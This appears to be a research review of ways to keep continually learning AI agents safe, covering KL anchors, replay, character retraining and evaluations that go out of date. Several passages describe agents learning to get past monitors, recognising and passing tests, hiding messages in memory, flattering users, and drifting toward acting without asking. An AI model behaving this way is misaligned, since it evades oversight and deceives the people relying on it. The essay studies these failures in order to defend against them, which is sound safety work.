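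*AltNet* (2025) points out that performance drops sharply after a full reset. Keeping several networks and resetting one at a time reduces the drop but doesn't remove it, because the untrained network can still choose actions. In a simulator this means a few bad episodes, but a robot working beside a cliff might fall before it relearns.

McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, therefore pull each unit only part of the way back. If $W_i$ are the incoming weights of unit $i$ and $\xi_i$ is a set of new random weights, the update is

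$$W_i \leftarrow (1-r_i)\,W_i + r_i\,\xi_i, \qquad r_i = \rho\,\min\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{16(u_i-1)}},\ 1\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is the strongest pull allowed, and $u_i$ is the unit's utility, estimated from the size of its gradients and scaled so that the average in each layer is 1. A unit at or below average gets the full pull, one 10% above average gets about a third of it, and one 20% above gets about 8%. Continual backpropagation instead replaces a unit completely.

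They tested the partial resets on a version of Slippery Ant that ran for 400 million steps, with the friction changing every 20 million. None of the 15 runs with partial resets collapsed. Under a strict definition of collapse, ordinary training and every method that replaces whole units collapsed in more than 40% of runs. On a series of ten robot-arm tasks, the partial resets had a final score of 0.200. Three methods that replace whole units had final scores between 0.100 and 0.155, which was no clear improvement on the 0.145 that the same optimiser reached without resets.

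Fifteen runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 18%. McCutcheon and colleagues also chose the settings by comparing final results across runs, which an agent that runs only once can't do. And because the method pulls the weights towards random ones, it restores the ability to learn but not earlier behaviour.

### Pulling a policy towards a reference

An anchor holds behaviour in place. The agent still maximises reward, but it pays a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually one that people have tested:

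$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[R(a)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

The KL divergence measures how easily someone watching the agent's actions could tell that they came from the new policy and not the reference. It is zero if the policies are identical, and large if the agent often does things that the reference almost never does. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. The best policy under this objective, derived for example in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), is

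$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference version of the email assistant asks before sending 90% of the time and sends without asking the other 10%. Asking earns 0 points and sending without asking earns 1.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Sends at once | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 0.41 |
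| 0.2 | 94.3% | 1.96 |

Nothing in the formula shows whether users really are tired of being asked or the reward is faulty. A weight of 10 prevents the assistant from learning something useful if users are tired of being asked, and a weight of 0.2 lets it drift almost all the way if the reward is faulty.

An anchor also preserves the reference's faults. If the reference flatters users 90% of the time and an honest reply earns one point more than a flattering one, an agent trained with an anchor weight of 1 still flatters users 76.8% of the time.

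One reply is to move the anchor, making the latest policy the new reference once people have reviewed it. Moving the anchor can also help learning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that training with a fixed anchor can stall. In their example, the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Training raises the average reward through other answers, while the best one becomes so rare that it hardly affects the updates. Recovering it can take exponentially many steps. A strong penalty would keep the best answer common but prevent the model from improving much. With a moving anchor, the penalty can be strong in each round, and the small improvements add up. In a practical test, *ARMOR* (2026) anchored long training runs to the best policy found so far, because anchoring to the original model quickly made performance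 worse.

But a moving anchor limits only the speed of drift. In the email example, with a weight of 1 and a new anchor after every round, the rate of sending at once rises over five rounds from 10% to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and 94%. A weight of 0.2 would have produced the same 94% in a single round. Only the review between rounds could stop this, and a reviewer who compares each version only with the previous anchor may approve every step. Developers therefore need to keep the original for comparison even after they stop training towards it.

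### What an anchor fails to hold

*ARMOR* explains that the penalty discourages the agent from doing what the reference rarely does, but hardly discourages it from dropping things that the reference does. If the reference asks for help 1% of the time, an agent that never asks has a divergence of only about 0.01. The penalty therefore does little to protect a safety habit that matters only on rare occasions.

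*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the penalty also fails when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not rare enough. Suppose the reference produces a certain output once in a million times, and a bug gives that output 10,000 points. An agent that produces it 1% of the time gains 100 points on average, while its divergence from the reference is only about 0.08.

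Anchoring an agent to a reference policy can also fail in unfamiliar situations. The reference is often a model trained to imitate people, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a good imitator must be unsure what people would do in a situation it has never seen. Because it can't rule out actions people would never take, it gives them some probability, and the agent can then pick the most rewarding of them with little penalty. They proved that once something unprecedented but simple to describe happens, some policies earn nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

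Such a limit becomes looser the longer an agent runs. An allowance of 0.001 per step adds up to 1 over an episode of 1,000 steps, but to 1,000 over a million steps. If the limit applies only to the total, an agent could behave exactly like the reference for years and then use up the whole allowance on a few actions.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested the argument by fine-tuning a language model. The model exploited the imitator's uncertainty, with bad but not catastrophic results. The researchers suggest anchoring to an imitator that queries a mentor when its uncertainty is high, but nobody can yet build a practical version.

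### Replay and repeated character training

Developers usually compute the penalty only on the agent's current inputs. According to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), this prevents forgetting only if the new data are close to the old. An assistant that now handles only calendar requests incurs no penalty when its answers to medical questions change. Replay, which mixes old examples into new training, covers such cases if someone has kept the old data.

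Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared an anchor (a KL penalty) with a form of replay (an extra 5% of ordinary, well-behaved examples). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on subtly harmful answers in one field, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions as well, and tested whether adding either defence during training reduced this effect. They picked the replay examples either at random or by how much more likely an aligned model was than misaligned models to give the answer. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions.

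| Harmful training data | No defence | KL penalty | Random examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Program code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The penalty kept the model from learning arithmetic with the meanings of the symbols swapped. Accuracy stayed at 1% or below, compared with 30 to 38% under ordinary training. The added examples did no harm on this task. The penalty did not interfere with learning a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

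The added examples protected the model only outside the field it was trained on. On legal questions, the model trained on bad legal advice gave misaligned answers 21.7% of the time with the selected examples and 22.7% without any defence. With the KL penalty, the rate was 8.7%. Kaczér and colleagues wanted a defence that leaves narrow training intact, but leaving it intact would be a weakness for a continual learner whose own job teaches the bad habit.

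Anchors may matter less for forgetting than their popularity suggests. Shenfeld and colleagues saw little forgetting in reinforcement learning runs that had no KL penalty. *Retaining by Doing* also attributes the reduced forgetting to the model's practice on its own answers rather than to the penalty, and found that supervised training caused much less forgetting when the model generated new examples at the start of each pass.

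For values and habits, the forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes repeated character training. Developers would briefly retrain the agent on its intended character every day before releasing the new version, in a cycle like Cursor's. In the drift model from earlier, this would remove a share of the accumulated deviation each day. The post doesn't test the idea, and the nearest evidence is mixed. Kaczér and colleagues' results suggest that mixing in a little good data during training helps a lot, but when Shao and colleagues gave extra safety training afterwards, it recovered only part of the loss. Character training also relies on a fixed description of good character, so it would keep reinforcing any fault in that description.

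### Tests that go out of date

A test result applies only to the version tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how a result can go out of date. In its example, a coding assistant refuses dangerous requests when tested. Users then push back, most of them for legitimate reasons, and the assistant learns from their satisfaction to refuse less. After six months the report on its refusals is wrong, though nobody attacked the assistant. The essay therefore describes evaluations as having a "half-life". If each update had a 1% chance of changing a tested behaviour, a result would have an even chance of still holding after 69 updates, or about two weeks at one update every five hours.

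Safety training has so far come last, so no later training could undo it. The forum post calls this the last-mover advantage. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes the similar point that much alignment research assumes frozen weights. Other protections also weaken when an agent keeps learning during use. Developers may remove dangerous material from the training data, but the agent can come across it later, or a malicious user can supply it one piece at a time. If the agent learns from a monitor's verdicts, it is in effect training to get past the monitor. The forum post suggests not updating the agent on any output the monitor rejects.

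Another approach is to make early safety training harder to undo. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trains a model to stay safe under any later fine-tuning that keeps it within a certain KL divergence of the original, and finds that most ordinary fine-tuning stays within that limit. A continual learner would eventually exceed the limit unless something constrained its updates.

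Testing agents repeatedly takes a lot of work when they have long memories. A tester can write an artificial memory as large as a real one, but Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that it is much harder to reproduce months in which each memory influenced what the agent did and saved next. Testing real agents at intervals avoids this problem, but it requires staff who may be busy with the next model. If each user's assistant has its own memory, there are also as many systems to test as there are users. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one assistant in a thousand, testers would need to examine about 3,000 assistants.

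The tests can also become training data. If they arrive in the same stream as ordinary work, the agent may learn to recognise and pass them. Testers can avoid this by testing a copy and discarding it, though a copy outside its usual surroundings may behave differently. Redwood Research also suggests using a copy without long-term memory as a monitor, since it can't have picked up anything from the working agent's memory. Without that memory, though, the monitor may lack the context to understand bad actions and so miss them.

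The Oxford essay expresses hope that researchers will learn to check a network's internal mechanisms instead, for instance whether the features behind its refusals survived the latest update. The tools for this don't exist yet, but such checks could run on every update and might reveal damage before behaviour changes.

### Bounded and readable updates

How often developers need to test an agent depends on how much it can change between tests. Developers can limit that change by training only adapters or selected layers. Most companies that update deployed large models already do this, according to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*. Developers can also measure how much the agent has changed since its last test and require a new evaluation once the change passes a limit, as the Oxford essay suggests.

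Bounding an agent's updates may limit what it can learn. According to the forum post, bounded updates could suffice for most jobs, but perhaps not for the hardest research. The post quotes Steven Byrnes, who doubts that a language model could invent whole new fields by adding text to its context, because models struggle with many connected ideas that were absent from their training. A bound also limits only the measured distance an agent moves, so it can miss harmful changes that are small by that measure, such as when an agent stops asking for help in rare emergencies.

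Because text memory is readable, a filter can check what the agent kept as well as what it saw. A developer can also delete a harmful note, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights, a task the Oxford essay compares to brain surgery. But Redwood Research warns that text may be too limited to compete with other kinds of memory, and that an agent could hide messages in it. Readers can also miss the effect of innocent-looking notes, such as the strategies that weakened refusals in Shao and colleagues' coding agent, which came from ordinary bug fixes.

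According to the forum post, companies will probably keep agents with unbounded, unreadable updates mostly in-house and release tested snapshots of them. Outside users would then get a frozen agent, which can't adapt when conditions change. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) describes a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A policy fixed after training eventually failed, while one that kept learning did not. Frequent snapshots would reduce this problem for customers, but the original agent would keep learning between tests inside the company, where it might be doing the most consequential work.
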